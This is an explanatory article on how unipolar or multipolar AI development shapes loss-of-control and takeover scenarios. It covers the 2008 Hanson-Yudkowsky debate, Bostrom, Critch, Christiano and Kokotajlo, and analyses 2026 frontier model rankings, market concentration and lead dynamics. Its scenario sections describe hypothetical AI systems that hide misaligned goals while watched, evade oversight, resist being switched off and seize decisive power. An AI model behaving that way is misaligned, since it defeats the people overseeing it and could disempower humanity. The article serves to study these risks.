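# Unipolar and Multipolar Development Assumptions in AI Loss-of-Control Scenarios

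## What the two assumptions say

Loss-of-control scenarios describe how people could lose the ability to direct or stop the AI systems they build. Every scenario rests on an assumption about who builds those systems, though writers often leave it unstated. Under *unipolar development*, one or two projects are well ahead of all others when AI becomes dangerously capable. Under *multipolar development*, several or many developers have comparable systems at that time. The assumption changes what has to go wrong for people to lose control and who could still prevent it.

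Suppose one laboratory is a year ahead of every rival. Its newest system does most of the laboratory's research, and training has given that system goals nobody there intended. It behaves well while its developers watch. It helps design a stronger successor with the same goals, and eventually the successor controls enough computers, money and machinery that nobody can switch it off. This scenario requires weak rivals. If three other laboratories had systems nearly as good, those systems might expose the plan or fight it, though they might also join it. But the scenario requires only one training failure, missed by one group of people.

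The multipolar assumption is that no laboratory is far ahead. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes such a scenario, the "Production Web", in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Competing technology companies sell software that automates management. Businesses that don't adopt it fall behind, so nearly all of them do, and the automated businesses come to trade mostly with one another, faster than regulators can follow. By the time people realise that these businesses no longer serve them, they depend on the businesses too heavily to stop them. The scenario depends on competition. A sole supplier could withdraw the software or slow its release, but if one of many suppliers did so, its customers would switch to a competitor.

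### Control and alignment

Both stories end in loss of control, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Because it covers "one or more" systems, the definition can apply to both unipolar and multipolar scenarios. It would not apply if a company used a perfectly obedient AI to subdue every government on Earth, because a human would still control the AI, even though all power would be concentrated in one place.

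Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human oversight. In passive loss of control, people adopt AI so widely, and rely on it so heavily for decisions, that they gradually lose control. Two related terms describe how humans lose power. An *AI takeover* occurs when one or more AI systems seize decisive power against human wishes, while *gradual disempowerment* occurs when humans lose influence as AI replaces them step by step, without any seizure of power.

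Active and passive loss of control could each occur under either unipolar or multipolar development. For example, systems from several developers could resist oversight together, which would be active loss under multipolar development, and a society could become helplessly dependent on a single monopolist's product, which would be passive loss under unipolar development.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control: the systems have sufficient capabilities, they have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. The number of developers affects the first condition as well as the third. Among other abilities, a system would need to be able to prevent its deployers *and other actors* from taking countermeasures, and how capable it must be to do this depends on what capabilities those actors have. A system that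 could overpower a world without comparable AI might fail if such AI were widespread.

A *misaligned system* pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned to a particular party if it pursues the objectives that party intends it to pursue. Specifying the party matters more when there are many developers, because each firm's system could do exactly what that firm wants while the combined result is one that nobody would have chosen. Uuk and colleagues also point out that misalignment does not always lead to loss of control, since developers might keep a misaligned system in check with strong enough safety measures. Every scenario therefore needs to explain why those measures fail. In the dominant laboratory scenario the system becomes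 too capable for them, while in the Production Web competition keeps pushing people to remove them.

### Three different counts

What does it mean to call a scenario multipolar? The AI Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* entry gives the usual answer: no single AI or agent takes over the world. Critch uses the word for scenarios with several AI-enabled superpowers. Neither definition mentions developers. At least three numbers are in play, and scenario writers often merge them:

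- the number of developers near the frontier;
- the number of distinct AI systems;
- the number of powers left at the end.

The last of these settles whether there is a *unipolar or multipolar outcome*. It does not follow from the other two.

If one developer runs a million copies of its model, it would be odd to call them a million distinct systems. The copies share their trained parameters, so they share any goals or defects that came from training. This is the purest case of *correlated failure*, in which many systems show the same bad behaviour at once because of a common cause.

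The essay *The polarity problem* contains a thought experiment in which each new artificial general intelligence has a ten percent chance of being aligned. If ten such systems were developed independently, the chance that at least one was aligned would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If the ten were copies of one model, the chance would stay at ten percent. This calculation leaves open whether one aligned system among ten would do much good. Real developers fall somewhere between these extremes, since rival firms train separate models but share many methods and much of their data.

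The counts can also diverge over the course of a story. In a faster variant of the Production Web, which Critch likens to a "flash economy", one company publishes bargaining software, outsiders use it to build dozens of autonomous organisations within two months, and three of these eventually divide the Earth among themselves. Something similar could begin with an *open-weight model*, a model whose trained parameters are public. Anyone with enough hardware can run such a model, so one developer can supply a very large number of independent operators.

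Multipolar development can also lead to a unipolar outcome. In a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, many AI systems work across the economy and none is dominant, until one buys more hardware, puts more resources into improving itself and gains a large enough lead to defeat all opposition. Most of this scenario is multipolar, so labelling it unipolar because of its outcome would be inaccurate.

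*Market concentration*, the degree to which a few firms hold most of the revenue, computing power or use in a market, is another separate quantity. If three firms with equally good systems earn nearly all the revenue, the market is highly concentrated even though none of them is ahead.

### The 2008 debate and Bostrom's vocabulary

The argument over one system or many is older than the present AI industry. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts in November and December 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement.) They agreed on much, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless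 to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1 percent and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent.

Hanson argued from economic history that good tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team pioneered the computer mouse and hypertext in the 1960s and set out to use its tools to build better tools. The team was as well placed as any small group has been to outpace the rest of the world this way, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

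Hanson then listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap widens when earlier wins make later ones easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It narrows when information leaks and competitors share standards. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. Much of the disagreement is about how strong this factor is. Hanson argued that economies have always contained loops in which one kind of growth speeds another, and that these usually add up to ordinary exponential growth, but Yudkowsky thought an AI that redesigns itself closes a loop that human economies never closed.

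Yudkowsky argued that the gains from self-improvement would stay with one system because AI projects had incompatible designs. A system could easily use an improvement to its own code, but the improvement would be hard to sell to a system with a different design, so the gains would compound within the first system. This was a fair description of AI research in 2008. It fits less well now that the leading developers all train large neural networks of broadly similar design, and a useful method from one laboratory often works in another. However, the trained parameters of the strongest models, which rivals would want most, mostly remain company secrets.

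Yudkowsky argued for the single-system assumption, but his post also grants, for the sake of argument, a community of AIs that trade improvements freely. Even then, he wrote, "The humans are not out of the woods." Biological brains cannot install the upgrades, so people would resemble a country that cannot adopt any of the new technology its neighbours are using. On this view, humans could lose control even if Hanson were right about the number of systems.

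Hanson later restated the local scenario in a passage quoted by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser. In it, one small team finds a set of innovations that lets its AI outdo the rest of the world, including other AIs, at some combination of innovation and theft. The scenario therefore requires the leading system to outgrow everyone else combined, not just the runner-up.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary that later writers use. One chapter concerns the *decisive strategic advantage*, superiority large enough to let one actor achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that this depends on the actor's situation, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Bostrom treats forming a "singleton", a single power that makes all the most important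 decisions, as a separate step, because an actor could have the advantage and decline to use it. He discusses multipolar outcomes in another chapter. Dividing the possible outcomes this way is sensible, but it encourages readers to think the division is between a world with one project and a world with many.

### Polarity and speed

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Later classifications treat its speed and the polarity of the outcome as two variables. Critch draws a grid with slow and fast takeoffs on one side and unipolar and multipolar ones on the other, then writes stories only for the multipolar column, on the ground that researchers had neglected it. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, sort seven well-known scenarios by speed, by whether one AI system takes over or many do, and by how the systems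 come to be misaligned. They use "takeover" broadly, for any future in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions, so some of their cases involve no seizure of power at all. On the first two variables the scenarios fall out like this:

| | One system takes over | Many systems take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | "Brain in a box": one system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's | Flash economy (Critch) |
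| **Slow** | Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage (Kokotajlo) | Production Web (Critch); *What failure looks like*, parts 1 and 2, and *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (all by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano) |

Every cell is filled, so neither takeoff speed nor the number of dominant systems determines the other. The two less intuitive combinations, a slower takeoff with one dominant system and a sudden takeoff without one, both appeared in the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky held that the argument for a single dominant system did not require a takeoff of one week and would still hold for one of two years. Hanson objected that if the AI were visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. Hanson expected growth to jump suddenly rather than accelerate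 smoothly, and he expected the jumps to be worldwide.

Still, four of the five slow scenarios are multipolar, and speed helps explain why. A *lead* (or lag) is the calendar time by which one developer reaches a given capability before another, whereas a *capability gap* is the difference in what their best systems can do at the same moment. The faster capability grows, the larger the gap a given lead produces. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If capability, on some agreed measure, doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable. Bostrom's case for expecting a single winner from a fast takeoff rests largely on this effect. It assumes that the lead stays fixed as progress speeds up, though. If rivals also learn to copy twelve times as fast, the lead shrinks and the gap need not grow at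 all.

Writers who describe a loss of control that takes years and includes visible accidents have to explain why people failed to react, which they would not have to do if a system went from harmless to unstoppable in a week. They usually explain it by saying that each developer or country fears falling behind the others. Their scenarios therefore tend to include many firms, partly because this explanation requires competitors and partly because the writers expect the industry to look that way.

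Experts have not settled on either assumption. Clarke and Martin cite a survey that asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. On average, respondents gave a 16 percent probability to a scenario with a single superintelligence, and 16 and 18 percent to the two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, in which many systems spread through the economy. About half of the probability went to war, misuse and other scenarios. The survey dates from around 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and is better evidence of how researchers divided the probability than of which scenario will happen.

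Fast multipolar and slow unipolar takeoffs are the less natural combinations, because each needs an extra condition. A fast takeoff can be multipolar only if the decisive breakthrough spreads almost at once, which is why Critch has a company publish its software in his scenario. A slow takeoff can be unipolar only if one project keeps its gains to itself for years, or turns a modest advantage into a large one while its rivals are still competing.

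## How concentrated frontier AI development is in 2026

In late 2026, frontier AI development looks more multipolar than unipolar, but it has very few leaders. The best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are about equally capable. Google's are close behind, and the best open-weight models trail by about three months on general tests. Development would still count as unipolar if two companies were well ahead of everyone else. Whether three months is "well ahead" depends on how fast AI is improving. The lead may also be larger than public figures show, because companies have stronger unreleased models.

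### Model scores

Most comparisons use an index that combines many tests into one number. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a weighted average called the Intelligence Index. In version 5, launched on October 27 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the score.

The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index differently, by combining 41 benchmarks (standard tests). It infers how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several of them, and a model scores higher if it does well on the hard ones. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) would score 130 and GPT-5 (2025) would score 150.

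In November 2026, which company had the leading model depended on the index. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra scored about 62, five points more than its predecessor, and Fable 5.2 scored 65. On Epoch's index, the two companies' best public models tied at about 174, according to the commentator Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Astra came first on GDPx, the research firm SemiAnalysis's index of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, although it was bad at software engineering.

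The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. When OpenAI released the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September, it scored 166 on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 164. But Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split the index by subject and found that Astra's lead came from mathematics, where it set a record of 170. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 was ahead, 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra five points behind Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index. Neither company was ahead in every area, and each index weighted the areas differently.

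Gaps of one or two points are also within the margin of error. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, according to the data behind its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A model's score can change even if the model stays the same, because Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive. That is probably why Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Lee's analysis but 166 by October 23, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied it.

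Google is the hardest of the three leaders to place because its position changed so much in a few weeks. At the end of October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the Intelligence Index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50, seven points behind OpenAI's best model. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, about two points behind OpenAI's best. A count of the leaders would therefore have found two in October and three in November.

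American developers ranked below Google are weaker, though not uniformly. In September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored about 67 on Artificial Analysis's separate index of coding agents, roughly level with GPT-6 Astra and three points below Fable 5.1. But coding is a narrow test of a laboratory. Amazon's strongest open-weight model, Ergo, is about six months behind the frontier on a general measure.

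### Why small gaps can mislead

A benchmark can't distinguish between models once they all pass it. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9 percent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on the hacking test ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so even a far better model could hardly score higher. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate this way within one to three years. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a well-known science test, for this reason in September 2026.

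Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each benchmark, so a fixed difference in capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed amount. If one model's odds are three times another's, the stronger model scores 75 percent on a test where the weaker one scores 50 percent, and 99.3 percent on an easier test where the weaker one scores 98 percent. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 25 points on the first test and about one point on the second.

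When Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in October, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. New models had come out in the meantime, so the new tests may not account for all of the change. Harder questions must have contributed. Secrecy may have too, since 60 percent of the new version rests on private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train for.

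Small differences in reliability also compound over long tasks. If one model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and another 99.5 percent, they look almost identical on short questions. On a 100-step task where any mistake causes failure, the first succeeds 37 percent of the time and the second 61 percent. At 500 steps, the figures are 0.7 and 8 percent. Real systems can notice and repair some mistakes, which weakens this effect. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more generally that a small gain in a benchmark score can be a very large gain in capability, "or the opposite".

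Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that top its index. For loss-of-control scenarios, the most important capability is AI research itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November that capabilities relevant to this research are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

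### Lag in months

Calendar time is easier to interpret than index points. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight model and found the day a public closed model first matched its score. The difference in dates is the lag. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps a continuous scale over time.

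Others have used the same idea with different tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives one estimate based on the length of tasks that models can complete, and also quotes Epoch AI's average. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks only at cybersecurity.

| What trails the best public closed models | Lag | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 93 days | December 3, 2026 |
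| Best US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo (Raschka) | 177 days | December 3, 2026 |
| Open-weight models on average (Epoch AI, in Mozilla) | about 4 months | September 2026 |
| Open-weight models, by length of task (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | September 2026 |
| Best open-weight model in cybersecurity (Barry) | 6–7 months | October 2026 |

Part of the spread comes from when the lag was measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, published the weights on November 4. The lag then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model came out, so a measurement taken just before a release is longer than one taken just after. The cybersecurity lag of six or seven months reflects a real weakness in that field, and it is the relevant figure for a scenario in which AI systems break into computers.

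These lags are also used to estimate the gap between the United States and China, which is a different measure. Tom's Hardware used Mozilla's figure for open models in the headline of *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, as a comparison with "frontier US offerings". The two gaps are nearly equal because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest American models are closed. Among open-weight models alone, China leads the United States by about three months. The American lead therefore belongs to a handful of companies that keep their weights secret, and most other American developers don't share it.

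Mozilla estimated that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is therefore 0.8 of a doubling, which means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can, a real but not overwhelming advantage. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed the same, the tasks would be about 21 times as long.

Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would draw level in about eleven months, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) give a good reason not to extrapolate. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, they argue that the gap moves in cycles, in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with an advance, then the others work out what it did and catch up. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning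 and agents) and find that in each era open models caught the first closed model in half the time it had taken in the previous one. On this account the gap will keep reopening, even if it closes faster each time.

### Revenue and concentration

AI developers differ much more in revenue than in model scores. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, close to double OpenAI's share. Pejic takes that figure from Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that is an investor in Anthropic.

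The standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of firms' squared market shares. With shares in percent, a monopoly has an index of 10,000, and a market of *n* equal firms has 10,000/*n*. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so one firm with half the market adds 2,500, while ten firms with five percent each add 250 in total. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

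Anthropic and OpenAI together earned $27 billion in the quarter, of which Anthropic earned 63.0 percent and OpenAI 37.0 percent. The index for the two companies is therefore 63.0² + 37.0² ≈ 5,340, almost three times the threshold.

The calculation leaves out all other developers, including Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX (which owns the Grok models) and every Chinese developer. Google is the most serious omission, and it is hard to correct because Google includes much of its AI in its office software and cloud services without charging for it separately. The calculation also treats consumer subscriptions and business contracts as one market, though OpenAI is strongest in consumer subscriptions and Anthropic in business contracts.

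The market is probably highly concentrated even with the missing firms included, although the figure of 5,340 is too high. To bring the index down to 1,800, those firms would need combined revenue of about $19.5 billion in the quarter, more than Anthropic's, even if they were all so small that their squared shares added nothing. They would need more if most of the missing revenue were Google's, because its squared share would add to the index. If Google alone had earned as much from AI as OpenAI did, the index would be about 3,570.

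Newer revenue figures hardly change the result. Parekh puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion in late November and says OpenAI is heading for about $70 billion. Annualised revenue extends a recent period's revenue to a full year, so it is higher than the quarterly accounts would suggest when sales are growing by half every quarter. On these numbers, Anthropic's share falls from 63 to 54 percent, but the index, which cannot go below 5,000 with two firms, only falls to about 5,030.

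Concentration is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead the leading laboratory is. The index is very high even though Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models are nearly level. A laboratory could also be a year ahead but keep its best system for its own research, and the index would not reflect that lead because the system would earn no revenue. High concentration is still relevant to loss of control because it limits how many companies a regulator has to watch, but it can't show whether development is unipolar.

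### Computing power

Figures on computing power are harder to use. Parekh reports that Anthropic has committed to buy about $895 billion of computing and OpenAI about $750 billion. These contracts are for future computing, so they show what the companies expect to need, not how many chips each runs now. They also can't be converted into shares of the industry's computing power, because Google designs its own chips and owns its data centres, so it doesn't need comparable contracts for most of the computing it uses.

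Model quality also does not closely track spending. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported that the figure surprised people in the field, who had assumed it was higher. The figure covers single training runs and excludes experiments and the computing that customers use. But if a frontier model needs less computing than outsiders thought, more developers can afford to train one, provided they know how.

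### Two-horse races

Parekh and Pejic both call the industry a two-horse race in articles published eight days apart. Parekh says the race is between Anthropic and OpenAI, while Pejic says it is between Anthropic and Google.

Parekh mostly compares the present positions of Anthropic and OpenAI, citing tied model scores, similar revenue and similar valuations. This evidence shows that the two companies are close, but Parekh set out to compare only those two, so it can't show that Google is no longer a contender. Pejic concludes from the companies' finances that OpenAI will struggle to keep up. Anthropic raised $107 billion around its stock market debut in November, Google can pay for AI out of its other businesses, and OpenAI's operating losses last quarter were 24 times Anthropic's, though the two companies' accounts are not fully comparable. Pejic may be right, but this is a forecast about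 funding, and on current scores OpenAI's best public model is level with or slightly ahead of Google's. The data behind the two articles fit a three-company race better than they fit either article's title.

### How often the lead has changed hands

OpenAI led for about a year after it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in March 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. Since then the lead has changed often, and at least four companies have held it on at least one prominent ranking. The fourth was xAI, whose Grok 4 briefly topped Artificial Analysis's index in July 2025.

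An exact count of frontier developers isn't possible because it depends on the index used. On Epoch's index, Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. OpenAI held the lead in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, and by late October it shared the lead with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On the Intelligence Index, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI by five points in September, one in October and three in November.

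The leading model can change hands frequently because of staggered release dates, even if no laboratory is overtaking another in underlying capability. If three equally capable laboratories improved at the same steady rate and took turns releasing a model, one each month, first place would change every month and the newest model would always lead by a month's progress. Some of the turnover since 2023 must be due to release timing. The turnover is still evidence against a long lead, as no company has stayed clearly ahead of its rivals' public models for a year since GPT-4.

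### Unreleased models

All of these comparisons use public models, but the takeover scenario with a single dominant laboratory usually begins with an unreleased model. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI appeared to have fallen behind Google after the release of Gemini 3. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told colleagues that an unreleased reasoning model was ahead of Gemini 3 in internal tests, a claim outsiders could not check.

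Measurements that OpenAI disclosed in late 2026 give a rough idea of the gap between internal and public models. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which includes the company's measurements of perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text. By Parekh's reading of the chart, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and is near 0.73 for an unreleased model. The drop from the best public model to the internal one is thus larger than the drop between the two public releases.

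In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own curve, which includes three unreleased models from August, September and November. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, pointed out that an internal model scores 186.3 on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index, while the best public model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. A commenter there estimated that Anthropic's models now gain about two points a month, which would make the gap about three and a half months, and that public models usually lag internal ones by two to three months.

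Neither disclosure shows which company is ahead internally. Each company measures perplexity on its own data, so OpenAI's 0.73 can't be compared with a number from Anthropic. Perplexity also reflects only the first stage of training, as Kaplan notes, and misses what models learn later through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's in-house index relies mostly on private benchmarks, according to a reference entry titled *Epoch AI*, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

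If a follower's public model trails the leader's by *L* months, and the leader holds its models back for *h*₁ months and the follower for *h*₂, the leader's true lead is *L* + *h*₁ − *h*₂. When both hold back equally, the public lag equals the true lead. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trails by three months in public, so if Anthropic's delay is two to three months and Moonshot released its model as soon as it was ready, Anthropic's true lead is five or six months. Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level in public, so the true lead between them is the difference in how long they hold models back, and it could favour either company.

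Outside inspection has not yet solved the problem of measuring a company's lead, because information that would reveal the lead could often help rivals shorten it. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

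## How a lead between developers grows or shrinks

A three-month lead is small while AI improves at its present pace, but it could matter much more once AI systems do most of the research that produces their successors. A better system does better research, so its successor arrives sooner and speeds up the next round. The first laboratory to enter this loop accelerates while the others still work at the old speed.

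### A worked example

Let one month of ordinary progress be the amount a laboratory improves in a month when people do the research. Suppose that research runs *m* times faster once a laboratory's AI passes some threshold, and that the rival passes the same threshold *L* months after the leader. In those *L* months, the leader makes *m* × *L* months of ordinary progress, so when the rival reaches the threshold:

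capability gap = m × L

If development speeds up tenfold for both developers, a three-month lead becomes a gap of 30 months of progress at the old pace, and a one-month lead becomes a gap of 10. A rival three months behind will still match the leader's present system in three months, because it also works ten times faster, but until then it faces the larger gap.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters think any gap can only grow, at an ever faster rate, once AI research is automated. In the example above, the gap grows from 3 months to 30 and then stops growing because both laboratories are working at the same speed. It keeps growing only if *m* keeps rising. If research runs 10 times faster in the first month past the threshold, then 20, 40 and 80 times faster in the next three, the gap is 70 months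 when the rival crosses the threshold and 140 a month later. The rival is still exactly three months behind in calendar time, so whether it can ever recover depends on what the leader can do to it in three months.

If *m* falls, which could happen if ideas become harder to find, the gap shrinks again. If both laboratories eventually return to the ordinary pace, the gap returns to three months, and the leader's large advantage will have been temporary.

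A limit on computing power also limits the gap between two laboratories if it holds both to the same maximum speed, but the lead can grow if the rival has fewer chips. Suppose the leader works at ten times the ordinary pace once it crosses the threshold, and the rival crosses three months later and works at only eight times the ordinary pace. The leader makes 120 months of progress in its first year past the threshold. The rival needs 15 months to make the same progress, so its lag grows from three months to six.

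### When the rival shares the speed-up

So far the rival has gained nothing from the leader's AI before building its own. That is unrealistic if the leader sells its AI to the public, because the rival's researchers can use it too. Let *s* be the fraction of the leader's extra speed that the rival gets while it is still catching up. The rival then works at 1 + *s*(*m* − 1) times the ordinary pace, and reaches the threshold that much sooner. For a three-month lead and a tenfold speed-up:

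| Share of the extra speed the rival gets | Lead when the rival crosses | Gap, in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 30 |
| 10 percent | 1.6 months | 16 |
| 50 percent | 0.5 months | 5.5 |
| All | 0.3 months | 3 |

If rivals get even a tenth of the extra speed, the gap nearly halves. A leader that wanted to pull away would therefore have a strong reason to keep its best research systems to itself, though it would give up revenue.

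### Takeoff speed and the number of contenders

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the length of the lead. If takeoff lasts days or weeks and the leading projects are months apart, the first project will finish its takeoff before the second begins. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects will go through it together, and none need be far ahead. At speeds in between, either could happen. Bostrom thought reaching strong superintelligence some months before anyone else could be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

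The argument is sound, but how fast a takeoff has to be for it to hold depends on how close the race is. Two laboratories three weeks apart would both be partway through a three-month takeoff at the same time. Like Hanson, the writer Kevin Kelly doubted that takeoff could be so fast. According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 6*, he objected that faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes.

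Christiano made the best-known case for gradual progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated in detail. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will transform the world almost as much. One objection is that a small biological difference made humans enormously more capable than chimpanzees. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build civilisations, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as possible.

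If Christiano is right, the runner-up's system is nearly as useful as the leader's. At the growth rates he gives, output grows about 4 percent in three months if it doubles every four years, and about 19 percent if it doubles every year. A 19 percent lead is valuable but does not look like enough to dominate the world.

Yudkowsky rejected the inference that similar technology has similar impact. A precursor might contain 95 percent of the ideas in a later system and have almost none of its effect. He argued that an AI has reason to wait while it can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing, and reason to act once it can hide everything. A small lead could then be decisive if the leading developer's AI had crossed such a threshold and its rivals' had not.

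Continuous progress alone does not keep competitors close together. In the worked example, the leader improves without any jump after crossing the threshold and still gets 30 months ahead. Christiano's conclusion therefore holds only if progress is continuous and either its curve is fairly gentle or the lag is very short.

### Kokotajlo's reply and his correction

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

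Kokotajlo started from military history, where the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He argued that a great power with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could have conquered the world. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, the required lead shrinks to between 0.3 and 3 years, and leads of that length are common in technology.

Kokotajlo described how one project could stay ahead of all the others while making only a small part of the world's discoveries. He imagined a set of projects that each discover innovations and either publish or hoard them. Every project can use the published ones, so the project with the largest private hoard is ahead. He did not expect leaks and spying to speed up along with research, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.

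In his illustrative scenario, the leader's advantage narrows to six months. He likens this to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but that figure is doubtful because it requires a speed-up of 30 to 300 times, and his stated speed-up is 10 to 100 times. At that rate, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30 years he thought sufficient.

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo himself identified a more serious mistake, which was confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in calendar time. He compared two projects that hoard all their ideas to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars, which represents the lead in ideas, grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead makes only 10 percent of its new discoveries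 itself and takes the other 90 percent from public research, that research acts like a wind pushing both cars equally and provides most of the acceleration. The distance between the cars then grows slightly, while the time between them shrinks dramatically.

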